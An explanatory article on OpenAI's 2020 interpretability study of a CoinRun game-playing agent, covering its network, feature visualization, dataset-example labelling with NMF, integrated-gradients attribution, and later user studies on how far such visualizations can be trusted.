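# Feature visualization and attribution on a CoinRun agent: what OpenAI's 2020 study showed and left unexplained

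## What was the agent, and what did it see?

A neural network learns its behaviour from data or practice, and nobody writes down the rules it learns. Interpretability research tries to recover some of those rules from the numbers inside the trained network. Up to 2020, researchers had done most of this work on image classifiers, which label photographs. *Understanding RL Vision* applied the same methods to a small network that acts, by playing a video game called CoinRun. Jacob Hilton did most of the work on this OpenAI project, with Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah, and they published it in November 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. They wanted to know which objects in the game the network detects, and how each object changes the network's forecast of success and its choice of move. They also wanted to know whether someone who understood this could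 deliberately change the agent's behaviour by editing the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and learns from a number called the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, makes a move and gets a reward, which is usually zero. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that it gets positive rewards more often.

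The CoinRun network has two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each possible action. The agent draws its next move from these probabilities at random, so it makes a move with a probability of 2% about one time in fifty, even if that move is a bad one. The other output is the value function, a single number that forecasts future reward. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, a DeepMind paper whose network the CoinRun study adapted, give the usual definition:

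V(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here x is the current situation, rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and E is the average over the ways the game might go if the agent keeps following its policy. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

A method that trains both outputs together is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. Training compares results with the critic's forecasts. Suppose the value is 0.90, the agent jumps, and the value at the next step is 0.93. The result was better than forecast, so training makes jumping slightly more likely in similar situations. If the value had dropped to 0.80, training would have made jumping less likely. Training also adjusts the critic's weights to bring its forecasts closer to what happened.

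After training, the value function plays no part in choosing moves, and the agent would play exactly the same without it. An explanation of the value function therefore explains a forecast, and it helps explain the agent's moves only to the extent that the policy relies on the same information.

### The game

OpenAI built CoinRun to find out whether agents learn skills or just memorise levels. It is a platform game in the style of Sonic the Hedgehog, but much simpler. In the version described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. The hazards between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Colliding with any hazard kills the character at once. The character can safely walk past boxes or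 land on them. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin, so the agent gets none for moving right or staying alive.

A program generates every level from a random seed. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Memorising levels helps an agent only when it trains on a small number of them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the IMPALA network on 100 levels, the agents completed 99.4% of those levels but 66.6% of new ones.

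The one thing the generator never varies is which end the coin is at. Throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end are the same event, and the reward cannot separate an agent that has learned to seek one from an agent that has learned to seek the other. (Later experimenters separated them by moving the coin.)

The agent has nine actions:

- Left and right change the horizontal velocity. They still work in mid-air, but less strongly.
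- Up makes the character jump, though only once the agent follows it with some action other than up.
- Up-left and up-right combine the effects of their two parts.
- Down cancels a jump if it comes immediately after up, and it also makes the character step down from a box.
- A, B and C do nothing. The original game had one idle action, and the other two are left over from work on other games.

The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The view stays centred on the character, and the coin is always further right, so it can appear only in the right half of the image. For most of a level, the coin is out of view.

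A still picture doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which the agent needs to know to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents learned adequately when given several recent frames at once, a memory, or frames with the velocity painted in, and that they learned fastest with the painted velocity. Each frame therefore has two small grey squares in its top left corner. The shade of the left square shows horizontal velocity, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the shade of the right square shows vertical velocity, from black (full speed down) to white (full speed up).

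These squares also distinguish the two versions of CoinRun now in use. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 randomly generated games that share the same 15 actions. The Procgen version does not paint the velocity into the frame. Hilton and colleagues used the original, so running their network on Procgen CoinRun gives it frames without the squares, which it never saw in training.

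### Two billion steps, and what a value of 0.95 means

Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The agent plays many games in parallel, and PPO then adjusts the weights to favour moves that turned out better than the critic predicted. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, which limits the effect of an unrepresentative batch of games. The researchers used the standard CoinRun settings but doubled both the number of worker processes and the number of games per worker. The agent therefore played 1,024 games in parallel, and with 256 steps from each, PPO collected about 262,000 steps before each round of adjustment. They report that the larger batches seemed necessary for their smaller network to reach the usual performance.

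The agent trained for around 2 billion steps. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's post announcing the game, gives an average episode length of about 100 steps, so the agent played roughly 20 million levels. By the end of training, it completed about 99.5% of levels. The IMPALA agents of Cobbe and colleagues, also trained on unlimited levels, completed 98.3%, but they trained for only 256 million steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the smaller network plays better, though it suggests that it isn't obviously worse.

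The discount factor was 0.999 per step. The coin is the only reward, so if it counts as 1 and the agent has a chance p of reaching it in t steps, the value function is p × 0.999ᵗ. Hilton and colleagues call this a time-discounted probability of completing the level, which is easy to misread as a plain probability.

If an agent is certain to get the coin (p = 1), the value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, when the coin is 100 steps away, and about 0.95 when it is 51 steps away. But the value is also 0.95 for an agent right beside the coin with a one in twenty chance of dying first, and for many other combinations of distance and danger. Cobbe and colleagues say an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. At the start of a 500-step level, the value is only 0.61 even if the agent is certain to get the coin. So the value can be low just because the coin is far away, and it rises slowly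 as the agent crosses a safe stretch. Distance alone can't explain a sudden jump or drop in a single step, because moving one step closer or further away changes the value by only a tenth of a percent.

The agent can't see how long a level is, so its forecast at the start has to be an average over all the levels that begin with a similar picture.

Because of the discount, ten wasted steps also reduce the value by about 1%, as much as a 1% risk of death would. This gives the agent a small incentive to hurry.

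### The network

A convolutional layer slides a small window across a picture. In the first layer of this network, the window covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which is 147 numbers. The layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and writes the sum at the matching position in an output map. Every position uses the same 147 weights, so the map shows where in the picture one pattern occurs. Each map is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. The first layer has 16 channels, one for each of 16 patterns. The next convolutional layer does the same to those 16 maps, so it can respond to combinations of the first layer's patterns.

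Pooling layers sit between some of the convolutions and halve the height and width of each map by merging every 2 by 2 block into one number. L2 pooling takes the square root of the sum of the squares, so a block that holds 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. (Some implementations average the squares first, which only rescales the result.) Dense layers come after the last pooling layer, and each of their units takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. The network replaces every negative result with zero, except in the final layer.

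The table lists the layers in order. The map sizes and parameter counts are calculated on the assumption that the convolutions use "same" padding, which adds a border of zeros so that the maps keep their size.

| Layer | Operation | Output size | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 7×7 convolution, 16 channels | 64×64×16 | 2,368 |
| | L2 pooling | 32×32×16 | 0 |
| 2a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 32×32×32 | 12,832 |
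| 2b | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 32×32×32 | 25,632 |
| | L2 pooling | 16×16×32 | 0 |
| 3a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 16×16×32 | 25,632 |
| | L2 pooling | 8×8×32 | 0 |
| 4a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 8×8×32 | 25,632 |
| | L2 pooling | 4×4×32 | 0 |
| Dense | 256 units | 256 | 131,328 |
| Dense | 512 units | 512 | 131,584 |
| Dense | 10 units | 10 | 5,130 |

The network has about 360,000 parameters, three quarters of them in the dense layers. One of the ten final units is the value function, and the other nine are raw scores that the agent converts into action probabilities. The value function and the action scores share every layer before the last.

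The starting point was the larger network in Espeholt and colleagues, which has 1.6 million parameters. Hilton and colleagues made four changes to it, hoping for a network that would be easier to read and would play about as well:

- They used fewer convolutional layers and more dense ones, to leave more room for processing that isn't visual.
- They took out the residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Without shortcuts, all information has to pass through every layer, so no layer can be bypassed.
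- They made the pooling windows sit side by side, with no overlap. Overlapping windows count some positions more often than others, and this leaves a grid pattern in the gradients (a gradient measures how much an output changes when some earlier number changes slightly).
- They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a block, with L2 pooling. Under max pooling the gradient goes entirely to the largest number and can switch abruptly to another. L2 pooling shares it out smoothly.

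The last two changes make sense once one knows that the study's main tools work by following gradients.

Hilton and colleagues report that reducing the number of convolutional layers, by their count from 12 to 5, seemed to matter most. With more layers, the units that detect objects were spread over several layers, among other units that were hard to interpret. With five, the object detectors were together in layer 2b, where the study does nearly all of its analysis. This was their impression from building the networks, and they give no measurements for it.

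The layers' windows make it plausible, though. Tracing back through them shows that one position in layer 1a depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and one in 2a on a patch of 16 by 16. In 2b the patch is 24 by 24, a bit over a third of the frame's width, which leaves room for an object and some of its surroundings. The patch grows to 42 by 42 in 3a and is larger than the whole frame in 4a. With so few layers, the network has few places where it could identify single objects.

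(The figure of 12 doesn't match the source. Espeholt and colleagues count 15 convolutional layers, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), which still uses the design, lists 15 as well. The network has three stages, each with one opening convolution and four more in residual blocks. Leaving out the three opening convolutions gives 12, which is probably how the smaller number arose.)

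The network also has no memory, so each move depends only on the current frame. Hilton and colleagues chose this to avoid having to visualise several frames at once, and the painted velocity squares make it workable. Enemies have white trails, which presumably help in the same way by showing which direction they are heading. But the network cannot respond to a buzzsaw while something else hides it, and this causes some of the agent's failures.

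OpenAI released nearly all of the study's materials, including the weights of the main model, the edited models, the models trained on fewer levels, and models for all 16 Procgen games. It also published browsable interfaces for every convolutional layer. The analysis tools are part of Lucid, an open-source library for visualising networks, and the interface code is in OpenAI's *understanding-rl-vision* (2020), a public repository under the permissive MIT licence, last changed in April 2023. The original game is still available and can be played from the keyboard. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues have archived its code, though, and rerunning the training requires TensorFlow 1.12, which dates from 2018.

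### Earlier work on Atari agents

Before 2020, this kind of work usually studied agents that play old Atari games. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy and the value function changed, which gave a map of the regions each output depended on. To test the maps, they trained some agents on screens where a row of "hint pixels" revealed an expert's move. These agents played like the controls, but the maps showed that they relied on the hints. The method shows where on the screen the information comes from, but not what the units inside the network detect.

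In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues did look at single units. They released agents trained with seven algorithms across 55 games, along with viewing tools, and found a unit that responded to submarines in the third convolutional layer of an agent for the submarine game Seaquest. They also used Lucid to generate images that excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible. This technique had produced striking pictures from image classifiers, but it only sometimes gave readable images for the Atari agents.

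## What do the parts of the network respond to?

A channel in layer 1a is fairly easy to interpret because its weights apply directly to pixels and can be viewed as a small picture. A channel in layer 2b has 800 weights that apply to the outputs of layer 2a, which are themselves hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for inputs that excite the channel and see what those inputs have in common. Hilton and colleagues tried both generating such inputs for the CoinRun network and searching for them among real ones. Only the search worked, and it produced the labels that the rest of their study relies on.

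### Making an image that excites a unit

Gradient-based feature visualization works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Calculate how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter (the gradient).
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Shift the whole image by a few pixels at random, and go back to step 2.

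*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the fourth step as

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

Suppose a unit's activation is 2p − q, where p and q are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient is 2 for p and −1 for q. With a step size of 0.1, each round brightens p by 0.2 and darkens q by 0.1, until p is fully bright and q fully dark. In a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the image changes, so searches that start from different noise can end at different images.

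The random shift in step 5 is called jitter. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) explain in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that without it, the search tends to produce adversarial patterns, which excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Many of these patterns depend on the exact position of every pixel, so a small shift ruins them, while a picture of a dog's ear still shows a dog's ear after moving one pixel. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists similar techniques, including rotating and scaling the image and penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels.

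The best-known results come from GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The *Distill* article *Feature Visualization* (2017) published images for all of GoogLeNet's channels. Google Research's post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

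The variety of the photographs probably helps explain this success. Dogs' ears appear in all sizes, colours and positions, so a useful unit has to respond to ear-like shapes in general rather than to one exact arrangement of pixels. A search for images that strongly activate the unit then has a good chance of producing an ear-like shape. But Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers refined the method's settings mostly on GoogLeNet, so some of the success may be due to tuning.

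### Clouds of colour

Hilton and colleagues ran the method on GoogLeNet and on their CoinRun network. In each network, they took the first three channels of the first layer and of a middle layer (2b in the CoinRun network) and made an image to excite the unit at the centre of each channel. They jittered the images by up to 2 pixels for the first layer and up to 8 for the middle one. The first-layer images from the two networks were comparable. In the middle layer, the method worked well for GoogLeNet but produced only featureless clouds of colour for the CoinRun network.

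Such and colleagues had similar trouble with Atari agents. Their image for an output unit of a Seaquest agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm seemed to show submarines and the seabed, but the image for one trained with DQN, the older algorithm that Rainbow extends, showed nothing recognisable.

Hilton and colleagues tried four kinds of fix, starting with larger and smaller amounts of jitter. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable because CoinRun frames are always upright and at the same scale, so learning to recognise a tilted or enlarged coin would not help the network.

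They had also noticed that the middle of the clouds tended towards extreme colours, the eight in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off, so they added a penalty that grows with the first layer's activations and tried it at various strengths. The extremely coloured area shrank, but the images were no easier to read.

Next, they changed the quantity that the search maximised. They tried caricatures, which exaggerate whatever a layer responds to in a reference image r. To make one, the researcher picks r and searches for an image x that maximises the dot product a(x) · a(r), where a(x) is the list of activations that x produces in the layer. Caricatures didn't help here, although they are often among the easiest visualizations to get working. Maximising combinations of channels instead of single ones didn't help either.

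Finally, they tried to train a network with more general vision. They retrained the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated sprites (the small pictures that represent characters and objects). They also added noise to the frames, some independent for each pixel and some correlated between neighbouring pixels. They experimented briefly with adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to mislead it. Nothing they tried noticeably affected the quality of the images.

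"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that gradient-based visualization works poorly on this network because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. The game contains only a few visual patterns, so a network can spot a coin by checking for one small arrangement of coloured pixels. This shortcut works well on game frames. But gradient-based visualization searches through all possible 64 by 64 images, almost none of which look like CoinRun, and the shortcut responds unpredictably to them.

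A lack of visual variety is a plausible explanation, but Hilton and colleagues tested it only indirectly. If it was the problem, one might expect the random sprites to help, but they didn't. Hilton and colleagues answer that simple shortcuts are enough to solve even the modified game. That may be true, but they had no measure of how much variety would have been enough, so the result gives the explanation little support. The comparison with GoogLeNet doesn't isolate the cause either, because the two networks differ in size, design and image resolution as well as in training data.

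A more direct test would be to identify the pixel pattern that a channel supposedly relies on, paste it onto a blank frame, and see whether the channel responds. Hilton and colleagues report no such test, and they list the cause of the coloured clouds among their open questions.

### Searching real frames instead

Hilton and colleagues instead used dataset examples, which they describe as a heavily regularised form of feature visualization. This means that the search is tightly restricted: it can return only frames the agent saw, so it can't produce images on which the network behaves oddly. The disadvantage is that a real frame also contains whatever usually appears near the thing that activates the unit.

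Such and colleagues had already used a tool like this to check their submarine unit, by finding the patches of screen that activated it most. Hilton and colleagues grouped the channels before looking for patches. They drew on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 *Distill* article about combining interpretability techniques that researchers normally study separately.

The researchers took a few thousand observations from the agent's games, spaced well apart, and ran them through the network. They arranged the output of layer 2b as a table, with a row for each of the 32 by 32 positions in each observation and a column for each of the 32 channels. One observation gives 1,024 rows, so 3,000 would give about three million.

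They then simplified the table with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). If A is the table, with N rows, NMF looks for two smaller tables W and H such that

A ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H.

H has k rows and 32 columns. Each row is a direction that combines the channels in fixed proportions. W has N rows and k columns, and gives the amount of each direction at each position. The researcher chooses k, and an algorithm then adjusts W and H to bring WH close to A, usually by reducing the sum of the squared differences between them.

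Here is a made-up example with three positions and three channels.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a coin | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At a wall | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| At a coin next to a wall | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two directions are enough to reproduce this table exactly, although real activations never fit this neatly. The first is (2, 1, 0), since channels 1 and 2 always respond together in that ratio, and the second is (0, 0, 1). The first position contains 2 of the first direction and 0 of the second. The second position contains 0 and 3, and the third contains 1 and 3, because (2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 3). A person still has to name the two directions, in this case "coin" and "wall".

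Ruling out negative numbers makes the result easier to interpret, because each position is then described as a sum of features, such as some coin and some wall, with nothing subtracted. This layer's activations are never negative, so the condition suits it. The rows contain no information about where in the frame they came from, so shuffling them would give the same directions.

For each direction, Hilton and colleagues found the observations and positions where it was strongest, and displayed the patch of the frame at each position. They limited how many examples could come from the same position, because otherwise the examples for a direction that also responds to the velocity squares might all show the top left corner of the screen.

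Showing patches was a sensible choice for a layer like this one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a viewer learns very little about the feature from the whole image.

### The sixteen labels

Hilton and colleagues extracted 16 directions from layer 2b in this way and labeled each by hand after looking at its patches. The table groups the directions by subject.

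| Subject | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Ground and walls | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; left end of platform (two directions); right end of platform (two directions); step |
| Boxes | Left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Coins and hazards | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle |
| The frame itself | Top/right edge of screen |
| More than one thing | Velocity info or left edge of screen; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |

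The question mark in the last label is theirs.

These results are much easier to interpret than the coloured clouds. Most of the directions have a recognisable subject that makes sense for the game. The agent travels right, so the walls in its way face left, and it has to detect where platforms begin and end to jump between them.

The 16 directions cover the game unevenly. Nine concern ground, walls or boxes, and only three have labels that mention a hazard. No label mentions lava or enemies moving left. Hilton and colleagues did find a direction for enemies moving left when they applied NMF to each channel's contribution to the value function, so its absence from this list doesn't mean that the network can't detect them.

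In each of two pairs, both directions have the same label. The network may distinguish between two kinds of platform end that were given the same label, or one label in each pair may be wrong. The patches alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and nobody outside the team labelled them independently.

Each NMF direction is close to a single channel, because almost all the weight in its row of H falls on one column. Sixteen such directions can describe only about half of the layer's 32 channels.

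### One channel with two jobs

The agent and the velocity squares always appear in the same place in a CoinRun frame, whereas an object in a photograph can appear almost anywhere. A coin detector scans the whole frame, including the velocity squares, and the network could use the detector's response to them for something other than finding coins.

Hilton and colleagues therefore made a second, "spatially aware" kind of picture. For each position, they found the observation in which the direction was strongest there and placed the matching patch at that position. They limited how often they reused an observation, and made patches transparent where even the strongest response was weak. The resulting composite frame shows what the direction responds to in each part of the screen.

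The left half of the coin direction's composite, where coins never appear, is mostly transparent except for white squares in the top left corner. The direction also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the agent is moving right at full speed.

The label "Coin" was one of the clearest on the list, but it didn't indicate that the channel also responds to the agent's speed. The dense layers can still separate the two signals, because they have different weights for each part of the screen and can treat a response in the corner differently from one near the right edge. But someone who uses the channel's total activation to measure how much of a coin is in view will sometimes be measuring the agent's speed instead.

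### What the strongest examples leave out

The patches show only what a direction responds to most strongly, which can mislead even when every patch is real. Suppose a direction responds with 5 to the end of a platform, 1 to a buzzsaw, and 6 to the two together. If the game has enough buzzsaws at the ends of platforms, all the top examples will contain one, and anyone looking at them will think the direction responds largely to buzzsaws, even though in ordinary play it would mostly be responding to bare platforms.

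Something like this seems to have happened with the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction. In a later comment on another team's CoinRun experiments, Hilton noted that it often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw, even though all of its displayed examples contain one. He had seen this in the published interface, which shows the network's responses throughout a game. Including examples that produced moderate responses, as well as the strongest, would have made the problem easier to spot.

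Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this matters for networks trained on photographs. They showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the new photographs came from the top and bottom of the unit's range, people who had seen real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme pairs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images as examples it fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who have seen a unit's strongest examples may therefore know little about how it usually behaves, and the CoinRun labels were based only on such examples.

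Hilton and colleagues also acknowledge that dataset examples may not distinguish what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If every top patch for the coin direction contains both, the patches can't show how much each contributes to the response.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can make this kind of distinction. They covered part of a photograph with a square, made a second copy with the square somewhere else, and asked participants which copy would still activate a given unit strongly. People who saw no examples of what the unit responds to were right 60% of the time, and those who saw real examples or synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the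 main object was still visible was right 63% of the time, so neither kind of picture revealed much about what causes the unit to activate.

### Did CoinRun lose much without synthetic images?

Experiments with people suggest that Hilton and colleagues lost little when synthetic images failed on CoinRun. Supporters of such images have argued that they should show more precisely what a unit responds to, because the search that produces them selects only for what excites the unit.

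In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested synthetic images of GoogLeNet's channels and used real photographs only as a baseline. Participants again had to choose which of two new photographs would strongly activate a channel. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing real ones. They also answered faster and more confidently with real ones. Participants who knew the field did no better than the others. Zimmermann and colleagues later found the same advantage for real photographs in every network where they compared the two.

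Those percentages are probably somewhat too high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-choice test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently because they could still compare the new photographs with the weakly activating examples and rule one out.

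The advantage of real photographs doesn't seem to depend on this trick, though. In one condition of the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. They were right 73% of the time with a real photograph and about 65% with a synthetic one.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a good synthetic image of a cat should excite roughly the same units in GoogLeNet as photographs of cats. They made synthetic images for the network's output units and compared activations layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

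Even on GoogLeNet, where feature visualization produces its most convincing-looking images, those images reach high activations largely along paths through the network that photographs don't use. This fits Hilton and colleagues' explanation for the obviously useless images on CoinRun, which was that the search had produced images outside the range the network had learned to handle.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activations from its extremes. Suppose someone knows only which images excite a unit most and least, and the two activations, say 10 and 0. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 5. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another unit with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between. This holds even if they also know that the unit belongs to a trained neural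 network.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and participants who got 82% right had clearly learned something from the images. But the theorem's logic also applies to dataset examples, since a few top patches don't determine how a unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods. They also warn that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images show whatever they like.

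### Attempts to improve the pictures

Several recent papers try to keep synthetic images closer to real ones. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until the statistics of its activations match those of real images, and participants in two user studies found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that constraints designed by hand can introduce biases, so that a picture may partly reflect what its makers thought an image should look like. It also notes that dataset examples take a lot of computation to search and may not include the most informative image.

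Choosing among synthetic images is another weak point of feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers applied the method to a network that predicts brain activity and made several images for a brain region that responds to faces. The image with the highest activation was not the one that looked most like a face. The researchers advise looking at a whole set of runs instead of relying on the highest score.

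For game-playing agents, Such and colleagues had suggested constraining the search with a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic game frames. This would rule out coloured clouds, because every candidate image would look like the game. It could also create combinations that the game rarely shows, such as a coin far from any wall, which would help to separate causes from the things that usually appear with them. Hilton and colleagues tried other fixes but not this one. The results would also depend on what the second network had learned about realistic frames, and Hilton and colleagues were wary of explanations that rely on another model.

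Even with better pictures, people would still have to judge what each feature responds to, so Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two harder tasks. Participants saw real examples, a synthetic image and heatmaps for a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph or described it in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses covering six image networks. People were most confident in their descriptions for a network called DINOv2, whose features were among the hardest to interpret correctly, so a label that seems obvious to the person writing it may still be wrong.

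The clicking task would work well for testing the 16 CoinRun labels. Colin and colleagues had to estimate where a feature responds in a photograph, but in layer 2b the response is known exactly at each of the 1,024 positions. Someone who had seen only the top patches for "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" would probably click on a buzzsaw, but in many frames the strongest response would be on a bare platform.

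## Which features matter to the agent's forecast, and can the maps be trusted?

A detector can respond strongly without affecting the network's output. The patches for a direction in layer 2b may show that it responds to the ends of platforms, but they don't show whether the end of a platform raises the value function, lowers it or has no effect on it. To find out, Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides one of a network's outputs among the numbers used to compute it. Researchers usually divide the output among the input pixels, but Hilton and colleagues divided it among the activations of layer 2b, so each share is assigned to a particular detector at a particular place, such as the coin channel near the right edge of the screen.

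### Dividing the forecast among activations

Cut the network in two just after layer 2b. Let A stand for the lower part, which turns an observation x into activations, and F for the upper part, which turns those activations into a value. Then

V(x) = F(A(x))

For one observation, A(x) is a list of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 activations, one for each position and channel. Attribution assigns each activation a share of the forecast.

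A simple way is to multiply each activation by its gradient:

∇F(a) ⊙ a, where a = A(x)

Here ∇F(a) lists how fast the value rises as each activation rises, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If F were a weighted sum, the product would give exact shares, because each gradient would be a fixed weight and the shares would add up to F(a). But the upper layers replace negative sums with zero, so an activation can have no influence while it is small and a lot once it is larger. The gradient at a measures only the influence at the activation's final value.

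Take a toy network with two activations:

F(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1)

If both activations are 1, a small increase in either raises F by the same amount, so both gradients are 1. The two shares of 1 add up to 2, but F has risen only from 0 to 1. The total is too high because it includes the early part of each activation's growth, when neither had any effect.

Attribution based on the gradient at a single point can also give an input too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it caused the entire rise.

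Their solution, integrated gradients, measures the influence all along the way. Start with every activation at zero and turn them all up together, as if with a dimmer switch, until they reach their actual values. If α is the setting of the switch, from 0 to 1, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The integral is each activation's average gradient over the whole path. In the toy network, the path runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 0 until α reaches ½ and 1 after that, so the average is ½. Each activation gets 0.5, and the total is 1, which is the true rise.

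The total always comes out right. Let g(α) = F(αa), the output at setting α. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ, evaluated at αa

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(a) − F(0). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. So

sum of attributions = V(x) − F(0)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten settings, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. For the toy network this average is exact, because five of the ten settings lie above ½. If the 1 in the formula were 1.1, the true rise would be 0.9, but the same five settings would lie past the threshold (now 0.55) and the attributions would still total 1.0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is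 off. Hilton and colleagues used only ten steps and don't report the error, though it would have been easy to check. Ten may be enough here, since only five of the network's eight layers with weights come after 2b.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting point where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. In the CoinRun network, the output with all of layer 2b silent, F(0), is about the same order of magnitude as the average forecast. The attributions therefore explain the difference between a forecast and a fairly ordinary one. If F(0) were 0.90 and the forecast 0.94, the attributions would sum to 0.04, perhaps from 0.07 of increases and 0.03 of decreases.

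Hilton and colleagues call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news". Good news can mean that the way to the coin is safe. It can also mean that the coin is close, because the agent's forecast discounts later rewards.

### From 32,768 numbers to four colours

Hilton and colleagues simplified the attributions with NMF to make them readable. They had also used NMF to find the 16 directions in the activations. The table had the same rows and columns as before but held attributions instead of activations.

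NMF only works on tables without negative numbers, and attributions are often negative. The researchers therefore separated each row into its positive and negative parts. A row of (0.03, −0.02, 0), for example, becomes two rows:

(0.03, 0, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0)

Subtracting the negative part from the positive part gives back the original. They stacked the negative parts underneath the positive ones, which doubled the number of rows and kept the 32 columns. A buzzsaw direction therefore has the same mix of channels whether it raises or lowers the forecast, so one colour can stand for it in both cases. If they had put the two parts side by side in 64 columns, NMF might have assigned a channel's positive and negative parts to different directions.

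NMF on attributions usually found more relevant features than NMF on activations when the researchers asked for only a few directions. To see why, suppose a wall detector typically responds with 5 and each unit of response raises the value by 0.001, while a buzzsaw detector responds with 2 and each unit lowers the value by 0.02. The wall detector has the larger activation, but its attribution is only 0.005, against −0.04 for the buzzsaw detector. NMF minimizes squared error, and leaving out the wall detector adds about six times as much squared error as leaving out the buzzsaw detector when the data are activations (25 against 4), whereas leaving out the buzzsaw detector adds 64 times as much when the data are attributions.

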